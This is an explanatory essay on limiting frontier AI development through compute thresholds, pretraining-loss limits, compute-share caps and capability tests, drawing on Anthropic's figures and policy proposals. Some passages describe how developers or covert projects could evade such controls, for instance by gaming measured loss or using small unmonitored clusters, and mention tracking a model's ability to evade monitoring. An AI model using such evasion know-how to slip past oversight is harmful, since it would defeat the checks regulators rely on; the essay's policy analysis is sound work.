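Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They recommend using it only to identify models that need further scrutiny, then choosing safeguards based on evaluations of those models. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Training also costs more as compute increases, so most small developers fall below a threshold.

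Outsiders can check compute too, because large training runs need many chips. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at full speed. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would take 10,000 of them about a year at that speed, and a company renting out that many chips could report it.

The main objection is that algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute a capability needs. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a dangerous capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today will drop below the EU threshold after about 15 months and take only $10^{26}/6^2 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after two years. At the 1.9-fold yearly rate measured for public methods, it would take $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP after two years, still above the EU threshold. The true rate may lie between these two, because some methods work best at large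 scale, and a developer reproducing a frontier model with much less compute would lose part of the gain from them.

A regulator might not need to lower the threshold at the same rate. Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold should rise if models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper chips bring in so many small developers that oversight becomes too expensive. Better defences could also make a capability less dangerous by the time many developers have it.

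The other objection is that a developer can replace training compute with inference compute. Ord argued in 2025 that this could undermine regulation by training-compute thresholds. Elsewhere he made the rough assumption that using 1,000 times as much inference compute improves a model's performance as much as using 100 times as much pretraining compute. At that rate, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP could match one trained with $10^{26}$. Each answer would then take 1,000 times as much compute, which rules out wide use but might not deter someone who needs only one answer, such as a way into a particular computer system.

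### What Anthropic's figures imply

Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Some of those models advanced the frontier, but SB 53 does not count them as frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents only if the incidents involve a frontier model, and encourages them to report others.

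Counting RL would not have put these models over the threshold, since the figures already include it, according to a clarification from McCandlish noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than $10^{26}$. The threshold may therefore cover a company's strongest model and miss most of the others. This supports the objection about algorithmic progress, but has less bearing on the objection about inference, since the figures don't show how much compute the models use when they answer.

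Anthropic had supported $10^{26}$ as a starting point. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) instead proposed a threshold of $10^{25}$, to apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

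David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs is about one hundredth of the compute used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Figures Anthropic released four days later weaken the objection that the threshold is too low, because most of the company's 2026 models were either below it or less than ten times above it. The revenue and spending test largely resolves the objection about smaller developers, but it also exempts a small developer that trains a dangerous model efficiently. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

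### Setting a cap

A threshold that triggers paperwork can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful. An agreement to pause or slow development needs more precision, because a cap set too high permits a dangerous model and one set too low forbids harmless ones. Suppose that $D$ is the estimated compute at which models become dangerous with current methods, $m$ is a margin for error, $g$ is the yearly gain in efficiency and $t$ is the number of years until the parties next revise the cap. Then

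$$\text{cap} = \frac{D}{m \times g^{t}}.$$

With invented values of $D = 10^{27}$ and $m = 10$, sixfold gains and yearly revisions, the cap starts at $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and has to fall to $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after one year and $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ after two. Fewer than 50 A100s could perform $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a year, and inspectors would find them much harder to detect than a data centre with 10,000 chips.

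The published scaling laws for agents predict game ratings, loss or pass rates, so they don't supply $D$. A forecaster who derived $D$ with a coefficient borrowed from another domain could be wrong by a factor of 2,000, as the comparison of Dota 2 with digit naming showed. If the margin had to cover an error that large, the cap would be about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Few governments or companies would accept a cap that low. If the cap counted only pretraining, the margin would also have to cover improvements made after pretraining, which Heim and Koessler put at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute.

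backslashN saw Anthropic's figures as bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public, on the reasoning that inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less compute than its designers assumed, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

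Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a covert project would still need $10^{26}$ FLOP to match it. The training compute and the efficiency gain are both guesses, and without better estimates nobody can say how long such a pause would be safe.

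### Limiting something other than training compute

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. More efficient pretraining methods reach the same loss with less compute, so a compute cap needs adjusting as methods improve, while a limit on loss does not.

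According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and describing three drawbacks of a limit on loss. First, loss doesn't reflect gains from RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Second, developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Third, a limit on loss would encourage them to use more RL, which could be more dangerous than better pretraining.

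Kaplan therefore proposed using several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed similar measures of AI's share of AI research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

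Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could cheat. If a very capable model never writes the letter Z, it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

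Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, meaning a stock of better methods that developers have found but not used. If a company broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, progress could quickly catch up with its old trend. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through RL. They still support the limit, because even a temporary delay gives more time and the parties could add further restrictions later.

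*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. The company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

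California may consider a law of this kind, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker presented on 7 December 2026 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would limit the share of compute used for AI research and development and delay the use of new models in that research. It could also lead to limits on how fast or how far capabilities advance, which the government would adjust over time.

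These proposals need different estimates.

| What the parties limit | What they must estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Compute at which a model becomes dangerous | Better methods and more inference get round it |
| Pretraining loss | Loss at which further training could make a model dangerous | RL continues to add capability |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | How much progress a given amount of research compute brings | Companies can mislabel research as other work |
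| Measured capability | Test result that indicates danger | Tests can miss abilities or give ambiguous results |

Limiting the share of compute is the only one of these measures that parties can start without knowing at what level of compute the danger begins. It slows progress from its current level, but can't guarantee that progress stops in time.

### Where capability tests work better

Testing a finished model is a better basis than compute for deciding whether a company may release it and with which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes a biological weapons test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model's help. The difference in their success rates measures the risk directly, whether the model's ability came from pretraining, RL or long reasoning. Anthropic's framework suggests that capability thresholds may eventually make more sense than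 compute thresholds. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the company's draft federal bill already uses risk to decide when the government could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Such judgements are hard for outsiders to verify. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which is one of the quantities Kaplan wants to track. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. A rival company or government would have even less reason to trust the result.

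Compute is easier to verify than capability if the inspector has access to chip records. Outsiders without that access overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish the figure in their release reports. Compute is also a more practical basis for rules that apply before training. California's yearly review has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can't use a capability test to tell in advance, because the test needs a trained model. Rival governments could also let each other inspect their data centres and count chips without handing over their models.
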